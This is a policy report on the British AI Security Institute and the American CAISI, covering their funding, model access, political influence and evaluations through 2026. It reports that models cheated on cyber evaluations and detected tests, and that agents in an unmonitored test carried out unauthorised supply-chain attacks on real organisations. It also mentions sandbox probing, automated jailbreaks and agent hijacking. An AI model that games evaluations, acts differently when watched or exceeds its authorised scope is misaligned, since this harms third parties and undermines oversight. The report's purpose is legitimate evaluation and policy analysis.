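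The institute has been open about weaknesses in its findings. In July 2026 it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model cheats when it reaches the answer in a way the testers did not intend, such as finding the file that holds the solution instead of breaking into the target, and this can inflate its score. Other errors understate capability. Standard tests cap the computing power an agent may use, and when the institute raised the cap, both the agents' measured capability and the apparent speed of progress changed.

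Rost (2026) writes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that recent models can also detect a test and adjust their behaviour, and argues that transparency rules become less effective once that happens. A legal right to see every model would not fix any of these problems.

### The fortyfold figure

The AI Security Institute published its main public account of what it has learned, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025 after two years of testing. Models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks had risen from under 9% in 2023 to about 50% in 2025, according to the accompanying press release, DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The length of some cyber tasks that models could finish alone was doubling about every eight months.

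DSIT said that the report would become a regular publication. The institute's list of publications showed no second edition as of late October 2026, but the institute has updated some results separately. In May 2026 it found that the doubling had sped up and that recent models were ahead of its earlier trend.

In its press release, DSIT emphasised a result about safeguards. The institute's red-teamers, testers who play the attacker, found that the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. DSIT called this "a roughly 40-fold improvement".

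The report's claim is narrower. The AI Security Institute compared the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, and the difference it found applied to certain categories of malicious request. It also found that safeguards varied between models.

One pair of models cannot establish a trend. The gap could also have arisen because the second model came from a more careful company, or because its developer had worked hardest on the categories that the testers chose. The time needed to break a model also depends on the attackers' skill, and a stronger team might have broken the second model in an hour.

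The figure also cannot separate the institute's contribution from the developers' own security work. To measure its effect, the institute would have to time an attack on a model, give the developer the results, and time the attack again after the fix. Ideally it would also time attacks on a second model at the start and end of the same period, before giving that model's developer any results, to account for improvements that would have happened anyway.

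The hours an expert needs to break a safeguard may soon be a poor measure of its strength. In February 2026 the institute published a technique called boundary point jailbreaking, which automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. With such software, an attacker may need only computing time to break a safeguard that takes an expert seven hours.

### Money, staff and a free testing tool

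Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, told CEPA that it succeeded because of early political will, freedom to operate, funding and the talent it attracted. DSIT has set aside £240 million for the institute over the four years from April 2026, or £60 million a year. That is about 0.4% of DSIT's £58.5 billion research budget for the period. The American centre receives roughly an eighth as much as the institute, according to the Associated Press report *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (WSOC-TV, 2026).

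Downing Street has also cited £500 million of new money from the autumn 2026 budget, but it covers cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils as well as testing frontier AI, so the sum is not the institute's budget.

The institute's technical team has roughly tripled since May 2024, when it had just over 30 researchers. DSIT calls its testing team the largest of any government's. Ordinary civil service pay would not have attracted these people. In 2025 the institute advertised its most senior technical posts at £145,000, more than half of it a special allowance on top of a standard salary. That is still less than a leading developer pays. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also credit the Civil Service Commission, the watchdog that enforces open competition for government jobs, with helping the institute recruit specialists urgently.

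Several early recruits came from Google DeepMind and other leading developers, which according to CEPA helped companies trust the institute. Such trust depends on particular people, and the institute's leadership has changed quickly. Adam Beaumont was director in December 2025, when he had been there only a few months. By November 2026 the institute had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell.

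The institute's most widely used product is Inspect, its free software for testing AI models. A test written in Inspect has a set of tasks, a method for attempting them, and a scorer that marks the results. The shared format lets one team rerun another's test and check whether it gets the same result. This is otherwise difficult because small differences in the wording of a question or the limits on an agent can change the score.

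Several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the United States, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. The institute has since added dozens of ready-made tests, tools for isolating agents while they work, and a tool for reading the long records of what agents did. Inspect gives the institute more durable influence than access to developers' models does, because no developer or foreign government can withdraw it. It helps others evaluate models, but it cannot make anyone act on the results.

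The institute also pays for research elsewhere. In February 2026 its Alignment Project, which funds work on making AI systems do what people intend, announced its first 60 grants, and new partners brought the fund to £27 million.

### The incident of July 2026

On 28 July 2026 the institute discovered that agents in one of its routine cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations outside the test. The agents had done this for some time without authorisation. One of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with something its targets rely on, such as software they install, in order to reach them.

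The incident was important because governments had built their institutes mainly to test models before the public could misuse them. According to Dunton's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, the institute concluded that harm may also come from capable agents that go beyond their instructions in research settings. A test just before release comes too late to prevent that kind of harm. Seven months earlier, DSIT had written that no model in the institute's tests had shown "harmful or spontaneous behaviour".

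The institute followed up on the discovery. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. In October it published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

The burden fell on outsiders who had never agreed to take part in a test. The institute also had reason to foresee the risk. In March 2026 it had published a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of sandboxes, the sealed computing environments in which evaluators run them. In April it reported that an agent inside one of its own sandboxes had worked out the institute's name and a human operator's identity, despite countermeasures. Yet nobody was actively monitoring the July test, and the institute admitted that active monitoring would have revealed the behaviour sooner. It announced security changes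 on 1 October and said that work remained.

The institute wrote the incident report itself, because Britain has no independent body that investigates AI incidents as the American NTSB investigates plane crashes. But it published an embarrassing account of its own failure, which is a reason to give some weight to its reports of good news.

### How the findings reach ministers

The institute has two strong routes into government, neither based on statute. One is the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that helps defend British networks. The two bodies have worked together on how researchers should report flaws in AI safeguards and how defenders can use advanced models. The other route is Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, who was also the Prime Minister's AI adviser when the *Frontier AI Trends Report* came out.

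In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute, the cyber centre and the digital department would develop ways to contain incidents involving AI agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine. He also promised changes to a cyber security bill so that organisations would report serious incidents and near misses. The institute's July incident may have contributed to these plans, but developers' agents had also broken into outside organisations during tests, and ministers had plenty of reason to act without it.

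Narayan's speech also included figures showing that something had changed, which is the kind of evidence the institute lacks. He said that a central monitoring service had helped to cut the time government bodies take to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. He also said that officials at a separate cyber coordination centre had used frontier models to find more than 400 software flaws in public systems, which the government then repaired.

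The institute's role in policy has also grown. On 22 September 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, committed Britain to working towards principles and standards for the most capable systems. Three weeks later, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) set out the practices its staff thought most urgent. It said the institute was not seeking to mandate requirements, but that the practices could later feed into formal standards.

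### The letter of November 2026

De Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), dated 29 November, warns mainly that developers are using AI to build the next generation of AI. Burnham told MPs the next day that the institute's directors believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them.

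According to a summary in the business magazine Inc. Russia (2026), Anthropic's Claude models did most of the work in 26% of the company's research tasks in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher was directing agents that did nearly six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. The directors reported no case of a company developing a new model without human involvement.

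Their argument does not depend on full automation. If models write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will hand the checking to other AI systems, and any error those systems miss could affect the next generation of models. Outsiders may learn of this late, because companies now use their strongest models internally for months before release and may never release some of them.

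The directors also gave reasons they might be wrong. Shortages of computing power and new training data could slow progress, as could the models' difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results. Many of the figures came from the developers' internal estimates.

The institute therefore discovered little of the evidence itself. Anthropic had already published the 26% figure in September. The directors added the judgement of people who had spent three years testing these systems and had no model to sell. A Prime Minister can cite that judgement to MPs more easily than a company's blog post.

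In addition to the new cabinet committee, Burnham said that he would use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI, with guardrails that include human control and independent checks on developers, according to 10 Downing Street. The institute is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Burnham offered its expertise to other countries and to developers. The directors were already planning draft voluntary standards on monitoring, transparency about automated research, and risk management, so on standards he was backing work already under way. Developers still have no obligation to accept the compact, the standards or the institute's help.

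The dates suggest that the letter itself did not change his mind. His calls with the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind took place the day before the letter's date. He had also been talking to the institute over the preceding days, and it published the letter at his request. The letter may therefore mainly have recorded what he had already heard in private. That would still be influence, but it would have come through conversations that have no public record.

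Commentators gave the institute part of the credit. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes a Financial Times assessment that AI had seemed "largely peripheral" to Burnham when he took office in July. Tom Ough of UnHerd thought it had taken both the letter and the cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry to get him "truly exercised" about the subject. On the day Burnham spoke to MPs, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his company was delaying the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety. The WSOC-TV report gives no sign that the institute influenced that decision.

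### Who vouches for the record

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London, has both criticised and praised the British institute. Its report *Under the radar?* (2024) concluded that evaluating a model cannot by itself show that a system is safe, because harm also depends on the product around the model and on who uses it. Its *Safety first?*, published the same year, argued that the British institute's voluntary arrangements left too much to the companies, and that the British institute's testing should be part of a wider regulatory system that could act on the results. By 2026, according to CEPA, the Ada Lovelace Institute was calling the British institute's output "world-leading work".

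The two verdicts are compatible, because the praise is for the quality of the research and the criticism was mostly about what happens to it afterwards. The 2024 complaint about access is partly out of date, since developers now show the institute far more than they did then. But the underlying objection still holds, as the 17 days without new models showed. By late 2026, ministers had gone no further on the regulatory system than promising amendments to a bill.

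Much of the other praise can be traced to the institute or its parent department. The permanent secretary who called it the world's leading government capability in its field runs the department that contains it. Bradley, whom CEPA quotes explaining its success, helped create it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the institute "highly effective" and say it has identified dozens of vulnerabilities, citing DSIT's annual report. But that report's performance chapters count the models tested and give no number of vulnerabilities. Beaumont (2025), writing as the institute's director in *Our 2025 year in review*, made a similar claim about its work with OpenAI and Anthropic. The number may well be right, but it comes from the institute itself.

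Outsiders can check some of the institute's record. Anyone can read the code of Inspect, and the institute's peer-reviewed study of how conversational AI persuades people appeared in *Science* in December 2025. The accounts from OpenAI and Anthropic come from outside the institute, though both companies have a stake in the matter.

Most of the evidence of what the institute has achieved is confidential, and journalists and academics cannot see it. But the National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, has a legal right to see departments' papers. Its auditors could count how many of the institute's reports led a developer to fix something and how long each fix took, and publish the totals without identifying the flaws.

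## What has happened to the American centre under two administrations?

The American centre has agreements to test frontier models from five developers, up from two under President Biden, and its staff have a strong reputation in Washington. But no official or company has to listen to them. In 2026 the White House removed the centre's director, told it to stop publishing its assessments, and made the year's most contentious decision about AI models with little apparent regard for its tests. The centre therefore does well at gaining access, the first step to influence, and probably at producing findings, but badly at getting those findings to decision-makers and persuading them to act.

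### From safety institute to standards centre

The centre grew out of an executive order that Biden issued in 2023, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The Commerce Department set it up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and voluntary standards. NIST suited a body that depends on companies' consent, because companies were used to working with NIST and it could not punish them. But the institute's head ranked below the director of NIST, who answers to the commerce secretary, so a warning had to pass through several levels to reach the president.

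In August 2024 the institute signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, which gave it access to their major new models before and after release. Within months, it had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 jointly with the British institute.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The institute stayed open, but the administration left it out of the AI summit in Paris the next month. In late May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) described a draft press release that renamed the institute but largely kept its responsibilities. Days later, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced a different name that dropped the word "safety", the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

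Lutnick wanted a place to check whether a model was safe, but said "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* reported that his department, in its announcement, complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

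According to NIST (2025), the centre was to be the industry's main point of contact in government for testing. Its new remit concentrated on risks that testers can demonstrate, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. The centre was also to compare American models with those of foreign adversaries, and to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments. This last task fits poorly with testing, because foreign governments will find the centre's results harder to believe if it must also argue against their rules.

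Some supporters of AI safety were still relieved. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie wrote that the change continued the institute's core mission under a new name. Over the next year, this proved mostly true of testing. The centre evaluated Chinese models from DeepSeek and asked for public comment on how to deploy AI agents securely. OpenAI's 2025 post crediting the British testers also reported that the American centre had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. An attacker could have combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent to take control of the computer it was using. OpenAI said that it fixed the flaws within one business day. This is the clearest public case of the centre changing what a company did, and it happened after the renaming.

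### The director who lasted four days

In April 2026 the Commerce Department put Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, in charge of the centre. Days later the White House asked him to resign, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Hindustan Times republished as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* and Axios both report that he held the job for four days.

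Burns's removal is well sourced, although accounts differ on whether he resigned under pressure or the administration fired him. The motive is less certain. Some unnamed officials told the Journal they had the impression that it stemmed from the administration's feud with Anthropic, but none of the reports quotes a White House explanation. The government could have had a legitimate reason to hesitate, since Burns would have been judging the models of his former employer and its rivals. But that concern would normally come up before an appointment, and Burns was removed four days into his.

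The removal does not seem to have damaged access, because three more developers signed agreements within weeks. It probably did more harm to the centre's ability to deliver its findings. The director takes findings to the commerce secretary or the White House, and has to be senior enough for them to respond. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026). The centre had three heads between April and November, when the government took its most important decisions about frontier models. This evidence is circumstantial, since nobody has reported a specific warning that failed to reach officials because the centre lacked a director.

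In April, Lutnick also invited two White House officials to help manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A senior Commerce official disclosed the invitation six months later, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information. If the official is right, White House control of the centre began in the spring, with the commerce secretary's consent.

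### Agreements with three more developers

In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. It had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit Lutnick's directives and Trump's AI action plan. All the agreements are voluntary, and they let the centre test models before release and keep assessing them afterwards.

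Under the new agreements, the centre would test models in classified environments and study versions with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*. Both provisions made the agreements more useful. A model with its safeguards on may refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent whether or not it knows how. With the safeguards off, it will answer, and testers with access to classified weapons research can judge whether the answer would work.

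The industry welcomed the agreements. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, called the centre the right home for this work, and OpenAI later urged the government to give it more resources and responsibilities. Companies may well value the centre's expertise, but they also have a reason to prefer it to national-security officials, who, analysts told the Journal, might judge a model risky and slow its release. The centre cannot do that, and some of the industry's support would probably disappear if Congress gave it that power.

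The department soon removed the announcement from its website. Transformer noted that the department gave no explanation, but the Journal's sources said the White House had ordered the removal while it finished an executive order on AI testing. Neither account suggests that the agreements themselves lapsed.

### The halt to published assessments

About a week after Trump signed the order, Cairncross and other officials told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while they put the order into effect, according to the Journal. Some officials resented this. They thought the order had given a new group work that the centre was already doing, and they saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more control over testing.

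The Journal's account rests on unnamed people, and the White House statement it quotes praises Cairncross without confirming or denying the instruction. The account has some outside support, since members of Congress were asking by August why the reports had stopped. But the Associated Press overstated the halt when it wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. On 17 July, weeks after the reported halt, NIST released *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on a Chinese model that anyone can download. NIST has since announced a guide by the centre on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing.

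When such reports stop, the public loses information like that in the GLM-5.2 assessment. The centre judged the model about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months before it, and about as good at cyber tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping to write software that exploits security flaws, and they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models used for comparison. GLM-5.2 resisted some attacks better than earlier Chinese models of its kind, but anyone who runs it on their own computers can get round the safeguards. A hospital's security team could use this information to decide how fast it needs to repair its systems.

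Assessing a Chinese model also carries little political risk, since it embarrasses no American company and supports the claim that America leads. The pattern would fit a halt that applies mainly to American models, though the reports do not make that distinction.

Despite the halt, the centre went on testing models and working with other agencies, so its findings could still reach officials with power to act. But they no longer reached state governments, foreign institutes or the companies that buy AI systems, and nobody outside government could compare a finding with the decision that followed it.

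Some secrecy is justified here, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks could help an attacker. But that risk does not justify publishing nothing. The British institute published its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview within a week.

The government has been just as guarded about its testing rules. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act for key documents on the voluntary testing framework. Cairncross's office declined to release them despite an agreement the two sides reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

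### The export decision on Mythos and Fable

In June 2026 the government barred non-citizens from using two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the company took Fable 5 offline, according to DeepLearning.AI's newsletter item *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. Tech Times' *AI Export Controls Fail Their First Real Test* (2026) dates the restriction to 12 June and attributes it to the models' cyber capabilities. The government used export controls, which limit the technologies that foreigners may receive. The Commerce Department administers these controls, so the officials who formally made the decision worked in the same department as the centre.

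Being in the same department seems to have helped very little. Transformer describes the decision as the result of a struggle among people the president listened to, including former AI adviser David Sacks, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Lutnick was apparently less influential. Transformer also cites a Politico list of seven officials who took part in the first discussions about Mythos, and the list does not include Fall.

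Fall did receive a briefing on what the model could do, and the centre seems to have tested it days before it went offline. He held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday. But Bessent and Wiles were the ones who then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access. Transformer also says that the centre played only a minor part when the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and later approved it.

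On this account, the centre had access and probably had findings, but they had little effect on the decision. The sourcing is thinner than for the other two events. Several outlets confirm that the restriction existed, but the claim that the centre's tests hardly mattered comes mainly from one Transformer article, which draws on Politico's reporting and hedges several points. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work.

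The centre's test results have not been published, so outsiders can't tell whether they supported the restriction. If the tests showed that the models could mount serious cyberattacks, the officials who imposed the restriction did what the evidence suggested, and may have relied on it without saying so. If the results were milder, the officials overrode them.

The centre could have helped estimate how soon people abroad would have the same capability anyway, which mattered a great deal to the decision. Tech Times called the restriction a failure because GLM-5.2, which export orders cannot restrict, appeared a day later and matched or approached the leading American models on cyber tasks. But the centre rated GLM-5.2 level with a model from February, which suggests that the restriction covered abilities that free models did not yet have but might acquire within months. That delay could be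 useful if defenders use it to repair their systems. The centre finished its assessment on 8 July, almost four weeks after the order.

### A third name and a new line of command

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an executive order that adopted the term "super intelligence" for artificial intelligence, according to Hindustan Times. In the field the term usually means a system far more capable than any human. NIST's *Super intelligence* page, which dates from 2017 and covers all of the agency's AI work, was last updated the next day. By 12 October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its remit, on NIST's page of that name, is close to the June 2025 one, with "SI" in place of "AI".

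The change in who directs the centre matters more than the change of name. On 12 October Reuters relayed The Information's report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. The Information cited an unnamed serving White House official, and the Associated Press cited two unnamed former government officials. The basic claim is fairly solid because the two outlets relied on different kinds of source, but it is unclear how many people moved and what they must clear with the White House.

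Critics told the Associated Press that officials might soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. The AP's report gives no example of an altered finding. But if an official told the centre to drop a finding, an informal arrangement would leave little trace, and the centre has nothing like the NTSB's public record of recommendations and replies.

The White House's closer involvement has also affected people outside the centre. Its request that developers hold back new models cut off British testers for 17 days that autumn. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute in New York, argues that the administration now treats model safety as a national security matter, and that this favours secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

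New York State has begun to test AI models itself. In November 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul launched a programme at Binghamton University with more than 80 scientists and computing power from a $500 million state partnership, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. The state has money and some independence from Washington, but its researchers can study only what companies disclose publicly. Unlike the federal centre, they will have no access to unreleased models.

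### What the centre has to spend

Most of the disagreement over the centre's budget comes from what each source counts.

| Sum | What it is | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $10m a year | Money that Congress appropriates | Associated Press |
| $10m over two years | Loan from the Technology Modernization Fund | Transformer |
| About $15m | Total for 2026, with half of the loan | Transformer |
| $20m a year, 2027–2032 | Proposed in the AI Security and Innovation Act | U.S. House of Representatives |
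| $100m | Proposed in the draft Great American AI Act | Transformer |

The Technology Modernization Fund exists to help federal agencies replace old computer systems, and a loan from it is not a permanent source of income. The loan explains much of the difference between two comparisons with Britain. The Associated Press counted only the appropriation when it put the centre's budget at an eighth of the British institute's. Transformer includes the loan and reports that the British institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff.

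A law like the AI Security and Innovation Act only authorises spending, and Congress must still provide the money in a separate appropriations act. House members tried to authorise closer to $100 million, but a procedural rule limited the bill to $20 million, the ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with $20 million the centre could do what it does now, "maybe a little bit better".

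More money might improve the centre's tests, but extra testers would not have given Fall a say in the Mythos decision. Transformer points out that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. This may mean that the American centre's testing is weaker, but the companies decide what to include in those documents, and the centre may have reported flaws that they or the government preferred to keep confidential.

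### What the AI Security and Innovation Act would change

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), in its draft of 16 June, would establish the centre in law, so that a commerce secretary could no longer abolish it by memo. The centre would stay inside NIST but be renamed the Center for AI Security and Innovation, its fourth name. It would make voluntary agreements with developers, evaluate American and foreign models, and help write voluntary standards. The bill expressly denies it any power to regulate or enforce. The secretary could hire up to 15 specialists on salaries as high as the vice president's.

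The bill would have made a different amount of difference in each of the three events of 2026.

- **Burns's removal.** The bill would probably not have prevented it. The secretary would appoint the director, who must have relevant experience but would have no fixed term and no protection from dismissal. Members of the NTSB at least have fixed terms.
- **The halt to publication.** The director could publish assessments when he or she thought it appropriate, which would make it harder for a White House official to forbid it. But the director could also choose not to, and a president who wanted silence could look for a more obliging director. The centre would need a developer's consent to disclose any information that the developer had supplied.
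- **The export decision.** Here the bill could have helped most. The director would have a right to join any process on AI policy that the president's office convenes among agencies, and could send assessments straight to the National Security Council. A few advisers on a telephone call might not count as such a process, however, and nobody would have to reply to what the director sent.

The bill would also bar federal, state and local governments from using information that a developer gives the centre to regulate that developer's related activities. This should make companies more willing to share information, but it would stop regulators from acting against a developer based on some of the best evidence the government has.

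The protection would be temporary, because the centre's legal basis would expire five years after enactment. The draft would also let the secretary study whether to move the centre out of NIST. According to Transformer, some lawmakers would put it in the Department of Energy, State or War, because the Commerce Department's mission to promote business can conflict with safety. The Great American AI Act would move the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and would have it license private auditors.

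The House Science Committee considered the AI Security and Innovation Act in the last week of June, but the bill appears to have gone no further by the November elections. If both chambers don't pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next one.

### The case for moving closer to the White House

Some observers told the Associated Press that the new arrangement could help the centre, since being closer to the president might bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that coordination with the Commerce Department had gone badly, so the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes decisions on AI.

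The Mythos episode supports that argument. If the centre had findings and the relevant officials did not use them, an obvious remedy is to put its senior staff in the same building as those officials. Britain similarly gave Jade Leung a double role as its institute's technology chief and the Prime Minister's adviser, which observers count among that institute's strengths. It would be inconsistent to praise that link and condemn the American one merely for existing.

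The British institute kept publishing its evaluations while Leung advised the Prime Minister, and it disclosed its own July incident. The White House removed a director and halted reports in the same months that it tightened its control over the American centre. Outsiders can therefore check some of the advice that British ministers receive, but very little of what the American centre tells the White House.

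The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, gives the optimists some further support. It will coordinate federal AI policy and report directly to Trump and Wiles, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, with vice-chairs from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. It has 120 days to report on subjects including AI risks, standards for advanced models and the dangers of excessive regulation. Its charter reportedly also proposes examining whether the law should require developers to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards. Such a duty could give the centre, or whoever received the reports, evidence that companies now share only by choice.

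The force has enough authority that it could turn the centre's findings into decisions quickly, but none of the members named in press reports comes from the centre or NIST. The June national-security memorandum also left the centre out of its section on AI threats, according to the Journal. Democrats object that the force has no basis in law. A later president could dissolve it as easily as Trump created it. Representative Lori Trahan, who helped draft the Great American AI Act, told CNN that the force lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress.

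The centre has so far gained attention, but no new funding has been reported, and only Congress can raise its appropriation. The force's report should arrive between early February and early March 2027, depending on which date the 120 days are counted from. If the report gives the centre a defined role in decisions on new models, the move to the White House will have fixed the problem that Mythos exposed.

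## What happens when testing depends on the consent of companies and foreign governments?

Most of the models the British institute wants to test belong to American companies, so it needs their consent. In autumn 2026 it apparently needed the White House's consent too. Britain regained access within weeks through diplomacy, but the minister who had lobbied for this would not promise that the access would last.

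### What a voluntary agreement covers

Developers let the institute test their models under agreements that are not public, so outsiders have to infer the terms from published tests and official remarks. The British government has published the broader memoranda of understanding it signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, which are voluntary and not legally binding.

*External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) covers the access that companies give outside researchers in general. Its topics include access before release, the cost and depth of access, whether the model stays the same during testing, and whether researchers who report flaws are safe from legal action. An institute has to settle most of these points with each developer.

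Depth of access often matters most, because the version of a model most useful to a tester is one the public never gets. On 1 December 2026 the institute published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that had taken five months to design, build and secure. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took it over in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The institute tested the models with their safeguards disabled. Paying customers get them with the safeguards on and would probably have seen refusals.

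The test network had no human defenders, and a misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than the network's designers intended. Even so, the National Cyber Security Centre used the result to tell British organisations to revisit their risk assessments. Without OpenAI's cooperation, that warning would have come later or rested on weaker evidence.

Less is known about how long before release the institute gets a model. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said in early September 2026 that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra the week before, ahead of its public release, but did not say how many days it had. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, so a team with only a few days could not investigate many unexpected results. A developer may also keep changing a model after the testers have finished, in which case their results describe a different version from the one released.

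The government also decides how much to disclose about testing. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute the same pre-release access that Google DeepMind had given for Gemini 3. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied that the government did not give "a running commentary" on models being tested, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The public can therefore learn that the institute tested a model, but seldom that a developer refused access.

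A voluntary agreement cannot guarantee access to a developer's next model, and it may give testers much less access than the developer's own staff have. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four private assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the evaluation, they can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No public document shows that the British institute has comparable access to OpenAI's code or training data. OpenAI said the agreements supported its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is also voluntary.

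### From the Bletchley promise to routine testing

Five months after the Bletchley summit, Politico reported that most of the leading developers had not let the institute test models before release, despite promising to. In May 2024, a committee of MPs also found that some developers had not given the institute their models, and asked the next government to identify any that had refused, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*.

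That complaint is out of date, because the institute published joint tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models before the end of 2024. But Narayan's answer in January 2026 shows that ministers still preferred not to name developers that withheld access, although the committee had wanted them named.

By June 2026 the institute had unusually good access. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that it had been one of a handful of organisations with both Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The US had restricted exports of the two models four days earlier. Another speaker in the debate said that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to act. The institute had done its tests before the restriction, but the US government had shown how quickly it could cut off foreign access.

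### The dispute of September and October 2026

On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 only to approved partners and did not give it to the British institute. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. In its announcement, Anthropic described the model as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", as quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. Anthropic also wrote that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad, according to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek account of Politico's reporting.

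Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, confirmed the gap in a letter to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, he wrote that Anthropic had "made clear" that no organisation outside the United States had the model. He added that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

Meanwhile, MPs were having trouble getting access to the institute. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to de Zoete dated 7 September, Byrne (2026) complained that the committee had been asking to meet the institute since July. The institute had finally offered a date when Parliament would not be sitting.

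On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until US agencies had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross heads. Two days before the report, both companies had launched new models, and Burnham had met Trump in New York on a trip during which he promoted the institute as a leader in AI safety.

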